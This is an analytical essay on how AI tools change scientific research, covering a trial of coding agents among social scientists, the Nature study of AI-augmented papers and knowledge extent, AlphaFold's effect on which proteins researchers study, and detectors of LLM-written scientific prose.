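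In *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?*, Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026) report that agents scored 77% to 81% on the test their World Bank team uses to hire research assistants. But the agents' code was complex, and the reasons for their analytical decisions were unclear. A supervisor can ask a new assistant why they dropped 200 households from the sample and expect them to remember, but an agent's explanation may be harder to trust.

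Software companies offer better evidence that review can become a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry over to finished software. Code reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Academic social scientists rarely have formal code reviews, so the same pressure could lead to longer hours for the researcher or more errors in published papers.

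Researchers may also have abandoned many of the extra projects, which could be a good thing. If an agent shows in two days that a promising pattern disappears once the analysis accounts for age, the researcher has saved two months. Counting papers would miss this benefit. But unless someone reports the result, other researchers won't learn about it and may repeat the failed project.

All of these explanations could be partly true. The evidence for bottlenecks is the most direct, because participants described them. But even without bottlenecks, a large rise in papers would be surprising in such a short trial. The team could learn more by asking participants what became of each project they started. If most projects were waiting for data, that would point to a bottleneck. If most had been dropped after the first analysis, agents would mainly be helping researchers test and reject ideas.

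### Topics and methods

The trial offers little sign that coding agents gave researchers their ideas, since the two groups used AI about equally for ideas and research design. But agents can affect what researchers study without suggesting ideas, by making some projects quicker to start. For example, a political scientist might have wondered for years whether closing polling stations reduces turnout, but never studied it because every county formats its public records differently and cleaning them would take her a month. If an agent cut that to three days, she might pursue an idea of her own that she had set aside.

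If many of the extra projects are like this one, agents are drawing social scientists towards questions they can answer with messy but available data. The number of project starts doesn't measure this shift. It also covers only empirical projects, so it can't show whether participants put off theoretical work to make time for them.

The team may have some of the data needed to tell whether access changed what participants studied. In the recruitment notice, the team asked each participant for a recent paper and said it would record the paper's length, target journal, number of results and related features. Comparing the topics of papers from before and after March would show whether people with access moved further from their earlier work than the control group did. But most papers finished within six months would still reflect earlier choices of topic, so a one-line description of each new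 project would be more useful.

Methods could change sooner than topics, because researchers can use an agent on projects they have already begun. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the worry that analyses by the same model may converge on similar choices. This matters for the 11-point increase in using AI for robustness checks, because more checks should make papers more reliable, but less so if Claude suggests the same ones to everyone.

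In the first survey, 88% of the social scientists gave a score above 5 out of 10 for AI's effect on researchers' ability to write publishable papers, but 70% were less optimistic about its effect on the social sciences as a whole. Anthropic suggests that they may fear crowded journals, incremental research and selective reporting. Faster analysis makes selective reporting easier. Someone who tests 20 unrelated false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one that looks true. Running those tests used to take months of coding, but with an agent it might take an afternoon.

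## The range of topics in papers that use AI methods

Publication records go back decades, so they can reveal more about how AI affects the range of research than a six-month trial can. In January 2026, *Nature* published *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, in which Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from the natural sciences. They identified 310,957 of these as AI-augmented, meaning that the title or abstract showed the use of an AI method. James Evans, a senior member of this team, also supervised the experiment on hypotheses.

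The team concluded that AI helps scientists' careers but narrows the focus of science. Its data show that AI-augmented papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, but the evidence that AI has narrowed science as a whole is much weaker.

### How the team found AI-augmented papers

The papers date from 1980 to March 2025 and cover biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

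The team trained a small language model called BERT to find the papers that used AI. The training examples were papers from AI journals and conferences and randomly chosen papers from elsewhere. One version classified papers by title and another by abstract, and the team averaged the two results. This method labelled 0.75% of the papers as AI-augmented.

Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts per paper. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.875 against their labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged papers that really use AI) and recall (the share of papers using AI that the classifier flags), and its maximum is 1. For example, a precision of 95% with a recall of 81% would give about 0.87. The classifier wrongly flagged one geology paper, apparently because it contained the word "deep", which described uncertainty.

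This test provides little evidence of how many AI-augmented papers the classifier missed. A random sample of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten AI-augmented papers, too few to calculate the separate scores that the team reports for 12 groups of papers. The sample therefore probably had a much higher share of AI papers than the full dataset. If just 1% of the 41 million papers that the classifier did not identify as using AI did use it, the classifier missed about 410,000 papers, more than it found.

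Misses on that scale are plausible, because many authors don't mention AI in the abstract. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) ran a different classifier on about 348,000 papers from the journal PLOS ONE. It found AI methods in 2.1% of the papers using their abstracts and in 7.6% using their methods sections, although the team didn't check the second figure for false positives. Hao and colleagues' results therefore mostly describe papers in which AI was important enough to mention in the abstract.

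### Careers and selection effects

Scientists who had published an AI-augmented paper produced 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who hadn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Hao and colleagues also followed 2.3 million junior scientists, defined as people who had never led a project. They treated the last author of each paper as its leader. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to become leaders, 1.37 years less than the others.

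Selection effects could explain much of these gaps, partly because the team counted anyone with at least one AI-augmented paper as an AI user, which makes people who write more papers more likely to qualify. Suppose AI has no effect on output and every paper has a 0.75% chance of using it. Suppose also that half of all scientists write 5 papers in a decade and the other half write 50. About 4% of the first half and 31% of the second would count as users. Users would average 45 papers and non-users 24, so AI would seem to almost double output.

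To address selection, Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in their third year with others who had similar records up to then but never used it. In this comparison, reported in the supplement, the AI users published 9.61% more papers a year and received 24.45% more citations by their tenth year. These advantages are much smaller than 3.02 times as many papers and 4.84 times as many citations.

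Even the smaller advantages may not come from AI, since a scientist may start using it when they join a wealthier laboratory. The matching also compares users with people who never used AI, so the comparison group excludes anyone who later wrote enough papers that one of them involved AI. Hao and colleagues think AI contributes to the advantages but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

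More papers and citations also don't guarantee better research. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that papers using AI were retracted more often than other papers in nearly all health fields and throughout the social sciences and humanities. In dentistry, which had one of the smallest gaps, the rates were 0.92 retractions per 1,000 papers using AI and 0.44 per 1,000 other papers.

### How knowledge extent works

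Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with what they call knowledge extent. As in the experiment on hypotheses, a model first turns each text, here a paper's title and abstract, into 768 numbers, which serve as coordinates on a map of science. Within each field, the team then draws 1,000 AI-augmented papers and 1,000 others at random, because a larger sample would tend to reach further across the map. It finds the average position of each sample, c, and measures the distance from c to the farthest paper:

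knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the position of paper i. The team repeated this 1,000 times and compared the medians.

For example, suppose four papers that don't use AI are at (0, 0), (6, 0), (0, 8) and (6, 8) on a two-dimensional map. Their average position is (3, 4), and each is 5 units from it, so their knowledge extent is 5. Four AI-augmented papers at (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4) have an average position of (1.5, 2) and a knowledge extent of 2.5.

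The measure depends only on the farthest paper, so one unusual paper can distort it. If three papers are at (0, 0) and a fourth is at (8, 0), the average position is (2, 0) and the farthest paper is 6 units from it. This group has a larger knowledge extent than either of the others, even though three of its four papers are on the same topic.

In the real data, the median distance was 4.63% lower for AI-augmented papers. It was lower in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields. Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI shrinks the "collective volume" of topics by 4.63%, but the figure is a difference in distance. On a flat map, a circle with a 4.63% smaller radius has about 9% less area, and neither figure measures how many topics are missing.

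The team also compared entropy, which is low when most of the papers are on a few topics. Papers spread evenly over four topics have an entropy of 2 bits, which falls to about 1.36 bits if 70% are on one topic and 10% on each of the others. AI-augmented papers had lower entropy in every field. One unusual paper hardly changes entropy, so the narrower range is probably not just a result of a few outliers.

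Castro-Torres and colleagues found a similar pattern in a dataset of 227 million works that also included the social sciences and humanities. In most fields, the share of works on the five most popular topics was about 20 percentage points higher among works using AI than among other works. A third to a half of the AI-based works also reported linear models, a family of standard statistical methods, compared with about a quarter of works using other methods. Scientists who adopt AI therefore often add it to familiar methods instead of replacing them.

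Part of the narrower range may come from the vocabulary that AI papers share. A cardiologist who uses a neural network to read heart scans and a geologist who uses one to read satellite images study very different subjects, but both abstracts will describe training a network to classify images. A map based on abstracts could therefore make their subjects look more similar than they are. Papers that share any other method, such as X-ray crystallography, might also seem to cover a narrow range of topics compared with papers that use all kinds of methods.

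Comparing AI with another technology would help separate the two explanations. Hao and colleagues compared how often scientists cite AI and nanotechnology papers, but not the papers' knowledge extent. If nanotechnology papers also had a 5% smaller extent, there would be little reason to think the difference was specific to AI.

Publication dates could also contribute to the pattern, because AI-augmented papers are mostly recent, while the others are spread more evenly over 45 years in which topics changed. However, the team found the same pattern using only papers from 2023 onwards, so dates are unlikely to explain all of it.

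### Why data-rich topics attract AI

Hao and colleagues attribute the narrower range mainly to data. A geologist can train a model on millions of earthquake recordings, but not on the few rocks that survive from Earth's earliest history. The team worries that scientists will neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena because data on those origins are scarce.

To test this explanation, the team counted how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appeared in the titles and abstracts of papers on each topic. Topics where these words were more common also had a larger share of AI-augmented papers. The correlation was 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022, and 0.43 from 2023. AI use had almost no correlation with a topic's earlier citations or its priority for funding agencies, so prestige and money don't seem to explain where scientists adopted AI.

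The highest of these correlations, 0.43, accounts for only about 18% of the variation between topics. Some of that may be circular, because people who use machine learning tend to write about datasets. Counting the words only in papers that don't use AI would avoid this problem.

Data availability doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. When the team compared papers only within groups of topics that used data words about equally often, the AI-augmented papers still covered a narrower range of topics. Counting data words may be too crude a measure of how much data a topic has, or the vocabulary that AI papers share may explain the remaining difference.

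Still, the explanation is consistent with the pull towards safer, data-rich projects in Google's survey. Hao and colleagues' results suggest that similar pressures existed before chatbots, when using AI usually meant training a model on a large dataset.

### Papers that cite the same work

A narrow range might matter less if the scientists working on popular topics built on each other's results. The team measured this with what it calls follow-on engagement, which is how often one paper in a pair cites the other when both cite the same study. For example, five papers that cite the same study form ten pairs, and if one paper cites the other in two of those pairs, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for studies that used AI than for other studies.

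Hao and colleagues think this shows "lonely crowds", in which many scientists gather around a popular result without interacting much. But engagement could also be low because the citing papers cover a wide range of topics. Cardiologists and geologists might cite the same image-classification study and have no reason to cite each other. The team's data give this explanation some support, because the papers citing an AI-augmented study had a 3.46% larger knowledge extent than those citing other studies.

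The speed of citation may be another factor. AI-augmented papers gain citations faster than others in their first years, so more of the papers citing them may be in progress at the same time. That would make it hard for those papers to cite each other, even if their authors follow the field closely.

### Has science as a whole narrowed?

AI-augmented papers can cover a narrow range of topics without narrowing the range that scientists study. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers on 100 topics, and AI then allows its scientists to write 75 more, all on ten of those topics. The field still covers all 100 topics. It narrows only if scientists work less on the other 90.

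Even if they did, the effect would be small while AI-augmented papers remained a minority. As a rough guide, suppose a field's breadth is the weighted average of the breadth of its AI-augmented papers and that of its other papers. If 10% of its papers used AI, a 4.63% difference between the two groups would lower the field's breadth by about 0.5%. Castro-Torres and colleagues put the share at 10.7% in the physical sciences and engineering in 2024, counting only works that reported a method, and at less than 5% in the other broad areas of research.

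A more direct approach is to track whole disciplines over time. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they picked random pairs of papers from the same discipline and measured how much their scientific terms differed, from 0 (identical use of terms) to 1 (no terms in common). A falling average would mean the discipline was becoming more uniform.

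The average stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics. It fell steadily in computer science, but the decline began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. So AI has probably narrowed what computer scientists study, but mainly by becoming a popular research topic.

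Much of the apparent sharp narrowing in health and life sciences after 2022 came from standard statements about licences, software and authors' contributions, which journals had made more uniform. Most of the narrowing, which would have looked like an effect of LLMs, disappeared when the team removed 105 common phrases. Hao and colleagues avoided this particular problem by using only titles and abstracts.

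These results make a large narrowing unlikely, but a small one could go undetected. Suppose 5% of a field's papers move to one topic, which lowers the distance between any two of them from 0.95 to 0.75. Only 0.25% of random pairs would consist of two such papers (0.05²), so the field's average distance would fall by just 0.0005, too little to see on a graph.

Hao and colleagues could look for displacement in their data. If AI narrows science, the range of topics across all papers should have shrunk more in the sub-fields where AI use grew fastest. Researchers can also study how a field changes after a tool arrives, as they have with AlphaFold.

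### Older methods and chatbots

Most of the *Nature* study concerns methods that predate chatbots. The most common AI methods in the papers it examined were convolutional neural networks, which recognise patterns in images, and support vector machines, which sort data into categories. Its list of AI methods also includes principal component analysis, a way of summarising many variables with a few that many scientists would call ordinary statistics. LLMs were only the third most common method, even among the papers from 2025.

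Hao and colleagues found consistent patterns in the 4.8 million papers published since 2023, but they call these results preliminary. Their classifier would probably identify a paper whose abstract mentioned using an LLM to sort medical records, but it would miss one by a biologist who asked ChatGPT for a research question and then investigated it in the laboratory, unless the abstract mentioned ChatGPT's role.

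The political scientist Henry Farrell, an occasional co-author of Evans, makes the same distinction between AI used for data analysis and LLMs in Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*. But he suspects that LLMs will make the narrowing worse. When scientists find a type of paper that gets through peer review, others copy it, and LLMs are good at reproducing familiar formats. Farrell's example is the survey experiment in political science, which he thinks is popular largely because it makes causal claims easy to publish. If he is right, research could narrow even on topics with little existing data, since scientists can run new surveys.

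More capable AI could have the opposite effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI fills gaps between things scientists already know. Weak or moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. Once AI can fill larger gaps, they have more reason to explore. These models are theoretical, but they show why results from decades of machine learning may not predict the effects of today's much more capable AI.

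There is also some evidence that AI makes individual papers more novel. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers adopting AI score higher than others on several measures, including how unusually they combine existing knowledge. The range of topics could still be narrower overall. If a hundred scientists each combine their specialism with image recognition, every paper may be an unusual combination, but all hundred will involve image recognition. Similarly, LLMs in the earlier experiments often proposed linking separate areas, which made many of their ideas alike.

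### Smaller teams

AI-augmented papers had an average of 5.6 authors, 19% fewer than the 6.9 on other papers. They had 31% fewer junior scientists and 11% fewer established ones. Smaller teams could affect the range of research because the same number of people can run more projects. The extra projects might explore new topics or concentrate on popular ones.

It isn't clear that AI made the teams smaller. Suppose half of a field's papers come from laboratory teams of eight and half from computational teams of five, and a few of the computational teams but none of the laboratory teams use AI. AI-augmented papers will have five authors and the others will average about 6.5, a difference of 23%, even though no team has changed size.

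Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, found no detectable effect of AI on team size through 2025. Fourie followed 2,279 research leaders and 36,186 of their preprints, and used each leader's abstracts from before 2020 to score how much their research depended on physical work, such as laboratory experiments. If AI affects team size, then as AI improved, the number of authors should have changed differently for computational and laboratory researchers in the same field. The estimated difference was less than one standard error from zero.

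This result is best read as a baseline, and Fourie doesn't take it as evidence that AI has no effect. Coding agents had only begun to spread by the end of 2025, and teams usually form well before they post a preprint, so any effect on the number of authors would be unlikely to appear before the second half of 2026.

Other evidence on team size is mixed. Fourie cites Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, as evidence that AI use is associated with larger teams. Bekkerman and colleagues found that average team size kept growing after 2022 in all five disciplines they studied, mostly in line with earlier trends. The main exception was computer science in Asia, where growth accelerated.

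Fourie's economic model could reconcile some of these findings. When AI makes research work cheaper, a laboratory takes on more of it, so its team grows at first, but the team shrinks once AI can do nearly all the work that members used to do. Under Fourie's assumptions, the turning point for fully automatable research comes when AI does about 91% of the tasks. In Fourie's central forecast, team size in algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science peaks in about 2028, if scientists eventually adopt AI for all such tasks. Teams in fields that depend on physical work would peak later or keep growing.

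The division of work within a team can also change without affecting the number of authors. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that since LLMs spread, fewer members of a team take part in the same research activity and each member has become more specialised, mostly in newly formed teams. For example, a team of six may still have six authors, but only one of them may now analyse the data, using an LLM instead of working with a colleague who might have questioned the approach.

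## How AlphaFold affected the choice of research problems

Selection effects make it hard to tell whether most AI tools change what scientists study, but the effect of AlphaFold 2 is easier to test. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures at once, which added much more to what scientists knew about some proteins than about others. Economists have used this difference to study what scientists chose to work on next. Biologists shifted towards proteins whose structures nobody had determined by experiment, but the specialists who run those experiments seem to have stayed closer to familiar proteins.

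### What the release changed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. To "solve" that shape by experiment, a laboratory typically purifies the protein, grows it into crystals, fires X-rays at them, and works out the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. This can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, mainly by comparing related proteins across many species, and gives each part of the prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that more than 3 million researchers have used the free database of these predictions, which has covered over 200 million proteins since 2022.

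Biologists learned little from AlphaFold's release about proteins whose structures were already solved, and a great deal about the rest. If research on the two groups had been changing at the same rate before the release, a difference in their rates afterward is probably due to AlphaFold. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. They subtract the change in the barely affected group from the change in the affected group. The same approach works for laboratories if a new model affects some more than others.

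### More papers on unsolved proteins

In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) followed 546,646 proteins in the SwissProt database from 2017 to 2024. SwissProt's curators link each protein to the important papers about it. Only 8% of the proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold's release. Hill and Stein left out papers that report structures, so they measured research on questions such as what a protein does and how it contributes to disease.

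After 2021, publications on unsolved proteins fell by less than publications on solved proteins. From 2017 to 2020, there were an estimated 1,208 papers a year per 1,000 solved proteins and 138 per 1,000 unsolved proteins. After 2021, the rate for solved proteins fell by 39%, to about 740, and the rate for unsolved proteins fell by 29%, to about 98. That is about 16% more than the 84 papers there would have been if the rate for unsolved proteins had also fallen by 39%. Without solved proteins as a comparison group, the decline would suggest that AlphaFold reduced research on unsolved proteins.

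Both rates probably fell because curators take time to add recent papers. That delay doesn't bias the result if it affects both groups equally. But if curators became more interested in unsolved proteins once they could see predicted structures, some of the 16% would reflect curators' choices rather than scientists'.

The comparison also assumes the two groups would have kept changing at the same rate without AlphaFold. Nobody can observe that, but the groups followed similar trends from 2017 to 2020. The estimate rises to 22% when Hill and Stein divide each paper among the proteins it covers, and to 25% when they count only papers about a single protein. By 2024 the gap had grown to between 35% and 40%.

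These percentages compare research on unsolved proteins with research on solved ones, so they can rise even if the total amount of research doesn't. Suppose each group is the subject of 100 papers a year, and ten papers move from solved to unsolved proteins. Unsolved proteins now have 110 papers and solved proteins have 90, a relative increase of 22%, but the total is still 200. In Hill and Stein's data, a relative increase of 16% to 22% would raise the unsolved proteins' share of research by roughly four or five percentage points, a modest change in direction.

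AlphaFold may not have caused all of the 22% relative increase in papers on unsolved proteins. These papers cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved proteins did, which suggests that AlphaFold contributed. But only about 2% of all protein papers from 2024 cited them. A 22% increase means that about 18% of the papers on unsolved proteins are additional (0.22 / 1.22), so most of the additional papers can't have cited AlphaFold. AlphaFold could still have led to these papers if many biologists looked up a predicted structure without citing it, or followed up a colleague's paper that used one. Otherwise, something else must have drawn them to these proteins.

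The public database has no predictions for proteins shorter than 15 amino acids, so Hill and Stein also compared unsolved short proteins on either side of that limit. Research again grew faster for those with a prediction, but the 95% interval for 2024 runs from about 2 to 200 times as much research. This supports the direction of the main result but gives almost no information about its size.

In one of their examples, the biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years studying how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish, and knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose structure was unsolved and which had no known role in reproduction. The prediction led Pauli's team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join to recognise Bouncer, and further experiments supported the idea. Pauli was still working on the same question,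 but because of AlphaFold she had a new protein to study. Many such cases would appear in Hill and Stein's data as a move to less-studied proteins, even if few biologists changed the problem they were working on.

### No similar shift in drug research

Drug developers have not clearly shifted toward unsolved proteins. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so an early step in developing one is to test which molecules bind to the protein. Hill and Stein found that such tests on unsolved proteins rose by 2% relative to solved ones, with a 95% interval from −22% to +34%. The data come mostly from published research, so they miss much of what drug companies do.

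Knowing a protein's shape may not be enough to start developing a drug, because researchers first need evidence that the protein matters in a disease. Such evidence may be coming, since papers linking unsolved proteins to disease were among the categories that had grown most by 2024, relative to papers on solved proteins.

*Impacts of AI in Science*, a commissioned project by Innovation Growth Lab (2025), offers more encouraging evidence about practical uses. It reports that research building on AlphaFold 2, and the researchers themselves, were 23% to 34% more likely to be cited by a patent. Selection effects could explain some of this association. Hill and Stein report that Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and patents might have cited their work more often even without it.

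### What happened to structure experiments

Hill and Stein found little sign that AlphaFold had put experimental structural biologists out of work or led them to study proteins it predicts badly. They examined 61,638 structures that laboratories submitted to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, between 2017 and early 2024. The number submitted each quarter did not fall. AlphaFold's average confidence score for the proteins in these experiments dropped by one point, which is small compared with the standard deviation of more than ten.

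The experimenters did use the predictions. A common shortcut in X-ray work is to start with the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the new data. Before the release, this was much less common for proteins when no similar protein had a known structure. By early 2024, when experimenters used the shortcut for X-ray structures of these proteins and named their starting structure, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

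AlphaFold therefore made unfamiliar proteins easier to solve, but Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that laboratories did not solve more of them. They followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and measured the share of each protein that AlphaFold predicts with a confidence of at least 70. They compared how experiments changed for proteins with higher and lower shares.

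After the release, a fully covered protein gained 41% more new structures than one with no confident coverage, other things being equal. Among proteins that already had a structure, the difference was 64%. Fully covered proteins without a structure had a 31% lower annual chance of receiving their first. Very few proteins have no confident coverage, so comparing the top and bottom quarters of proteins by coverage is more realistic. In that comparison, the top quarter gained 14% more new structures overall and 21% more among proteins that already had one.

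Mohnen and Gans explain this by two opposing effects. A prediction lowers the cost of an experiment, but it also lowers the experiment's value if the main result would have been the structure AlphaFold already provides. Suppose a protein's first structure is worth 10 units to a laboratory and costs 7, while a structure of a solved protein bound to a drug is worth 9 and costs 8. The laboratory prefers the first structure because it gains 3 instead of 1. If AlphaFold then cuts both costs to 5 but lowers the value of the first structure to 6, the gains become 1 and 4, so the laboratory returns to the solved protein.

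The types of structure that laboratories produced fit this account. For fully covered proteins, relative to those with no confident coverage, structures showing a protein in a new shape rose by 41%, structures with a previously unseen overall fold fell by 62%, and first structures from a family of related proteins fell by 49%. The first structures that laboratories produced also became more similar to proteins that had already been solved.

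The fall in first structures is the weakest of these results. Mohnen and Gans found a fall even when they ran the analysis as if AlphaFold had been released in 2016, so part of the decline was already under way. Their overall gain of 41% also depends on statistical adjustments. In the raw data, experiments grew most for the proteins that AlphaFold predicts least well. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to better electron microscopes, which helped laboratories determine the structures of large proteins and those embedded in cell membranes. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the 41% estimate is reliable only if the adjustment for those proteins is correct.

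### Why the studies seem to disagree

The table gives the main estimates, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Study and comparison | What it counts | Relative change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein: unsolved against solved proteins | Papers other than structure papers | +16% | +14% to +19% |
| | The same, dividing each paper among its proteins | +22% | +19% to +26% |
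| | Early drug tests | +2% | −22% to +34% |
| Mohnen and Gans: full against no confident coverage | All new structures | +41% | +17% to +69% |
| | Further structures of solved proteins | +64% | +29% to +109% |
| | First structures of unsolved proteins | −31% | Excludes zero |

Hill and Stein conclude that AlphaFold broadened research, while Mohnen and Gans conclude that it deepened knowledge of familiar areas. Both can be right, because they measured different activities. A biologist who wants to know what a protein does can now start from its predicted structure, even if no one has determined the structure experimentally. Pauli's team, for example, could use the predicted structure of Tmem81 without waiting for a laboratory to determine it. But because a prediction is already available, a structural biologist has less to gain from determining the structure experimentally.

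Hill and Stein's results on the number of experiments are also compatible with Mohnen and Gans's. Hill and Stein found that the total stayed about the same, while Mohnen and Gans compared proteins with each other. Laboratories can move from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones without changing the total. Mohnen and Gans also had data up to 2025, and the differences they found grew over time.

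Studies disagree on whether experimenters now favour the proteins that AlphaFold predicts well. Mohnen and Gans found a move towards them, and Hill and Stein found almost no change. A third 2026 paper, Qian's *AI in the Lab*, compared proteins within narrow classes and found a move away from those whose AlphaFold predictions had average confidence above 90, especially if few other researchers needed their structures. Mohnen and Gans report the same pattern with other thresholds, so different cutoffs probably don't explain the disagreement.

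AlphaFold's effect may depend on the experimental method. Qian found a decline in X-ray work, where laboratories already had good shortcuts. Mohnen and Gans found their clearest increase, 68%, in electron microscopy of frozen proteins, and their estimate for X-ray work was too uncertain to rule out no change. AlphaFold may have replaced some routine X-ray experiments while encouraging more complicated work with microscopes. This is only a plausible guess until someone applies both studies' comparisons to the same experiments.

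In *Responding to Advances in AI*, Cavalli studied the academic laboratories that competed with AlphaFold in a regular contest to predict protein structures. The first version of AlphaFold won in 2018, and these laboratories suddenly faced a better solution to the problem they had been working on. According to Hill and Stein, laboratories led by life science specialists responded by hiring more computer scientists. This result is about hiring and doesn't show whether the laboratories changed which proteins they studied, though new skills could eventually lead a laboratory to new questions.

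### Experiments as training data

The choice of experiments also affects later AI models, because AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had solved. Structures of unfamiliar proteins could help later models most in areas where those models have little data. But the laboratory that solves a structure gets little of that benefit. If the structure is worth τ to later models and the laboratory captures a share θ, it ignores the remaining (1 − θ)τ when choosing experiments.

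For example, a laboratory might choose between an unfamiliar protein, whose structure is worth 3 units to it now and 10 later as training data for models, and a familiar one, worth 5 now and 1 later. If the laboratory receives only a tenth of the later value, the unfamiliar protein is worth 4 to it and the familiar one 5.1, so it picks the familiar one, even though the unfamiliar one is worth more in total (13 versus 6). Mohnen and Gans suggest that funders could correct this by rewarding experiments in new areas. They didn't test whether the missing structures of unfamiliar proteins have made any later model worse, and new shapes of familiar proteins are also useful training data.

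### How far the results apply to LLMs

Using LLMs may not lead to the same shift towards unsolved proteins. AlphaFold's average confidence score was almost the same for solved proteins (87.8 out of 100) as for unsolved ones (87.5), so its predictions added the most new information about the unsolved ones. LLMs learn largely from what people have written, and the solved proteins had about nine times as many papers each. A biologist may therefore get a less detailed answer from an LLM about a little-studied protein than about a well-studied one, which would favour research on the well-studied protein.

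AlphaFold gives everyone the same prediction for a protein without recommending that they study it. An LLM can recommend research questions, so it could lead many scientists to the same ones in a way that a database of structures doesn't. But an LLM can also help with many more stages of research, including some that remained bottlenecks after AlphaFold, such as working out from scattered papers whether a protein matters in a disease.

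The two forces in Mohnen and Gans's model should apply beyond the setting they studied. When AI makes something easy to get, scientists have less reason to produce it themselves and more reason to do work that uses it. For instance, if a coding agent can build a standard dataset from public records in an afternoon, fewer economists may build one by hand, and more may start studies that need it. Whether that broadens research depends on whether the agent works as well with obscure records as with popular ones.

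Economists will struggle to measure LLMs' effect on the choice of research problems as cleanly as they measured AlphaFold's. ChatGPT became available to every field at once and has kept improving. There is also no comparison group like the proteins whose structures were already known, for which AlphaFold added almost nothing.

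## Papers and grant proposals written with language models

Studies of LLM use lack a natural comparison group like the one for AlphaFold, but researchers have estimated who adopted LLMs and when from the traces LLMs leave in prose. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind and analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. It found that scientists who started using LLMs posted more papers and cited a slightly different mix of earlier work.

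Critics replied that the method would show a rise in output even if LLMs had no effect. A later study of grant proposals, which used a similar detector, bears more directly on what scientists choose to study.

### Detecting an LLM in an abstract

LLMs use some words much more often than scientists do. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "underscore" and "exhibit" became more common after 2022, while plain words such as "good" and "show" became rarer. To detect LLM use, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. This let them estimate α, the share of LLM-modified text in a later abstract.

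Suppose a word appears in 2% of sentences by people and 10% of sentences by an LLM. In a text with a share α of LLM sentences, it should appear in

(1 − α) × 2% + α × 10%

of all sentences. If it actually appears in 4%, α is 25%. The real method uses many words at once and picks the α that makes the observed text most likely. An abstract counts as LLM-assisted if its α exceeds a threshold, such as 10%.

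The estimate is more reliable for thousands of abstracts together than for a single one, which may have only eight sentences. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that this type of detector gave consistently low estimates for text from 2022, when few scientists could have used ChatGPT. But if the detector wrongly flags even 3% of abstracts, an author who writes ten papers has a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once (1 − 0.97^10).

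The detector also misses authors who edit the LLM's text heavily or avoid the words it overuses. According to *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), authors began dropping several of these words in March and April 2024, as soon as researchers publicised them. Bekkerman and colleagues found that use of "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

Checking only abstracts misses even more LLM use. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) compared how often words typical of LLM writing appeared with what earlier trends predicted. They estimated that by December 2025, 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of LLM use somewhere in the main text, compared with 68% of abstracts. Passages from discussion sections were about twice as likely to show signs as passages of the same length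 from methods sections. If these estimates are right, researchers will soon struggle to find non-users to compare with users, and many apparent non-users will be people whose LLM use the detector missed.

### Output before and after adoption

Kusumegi and colleagues dated each author's adoption of LLMs to the month of their first LLM-assisted abstract. They compared the change in the author's number of preprints per month with the change among similar authors who hadn't adopted them. The comparison covered 168,553 authors and excluded papers in the core areas of AI research, where output was growing rapidly anyway.

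The table shows the estimated rise in output in three preprint archives. The team inferred authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions.

| Group | arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | bioRxiv (biology) | SSRN (social science, law and humanities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36% | 53% | 60% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 38% | 89% | 89% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 24% | 40% | 46% |

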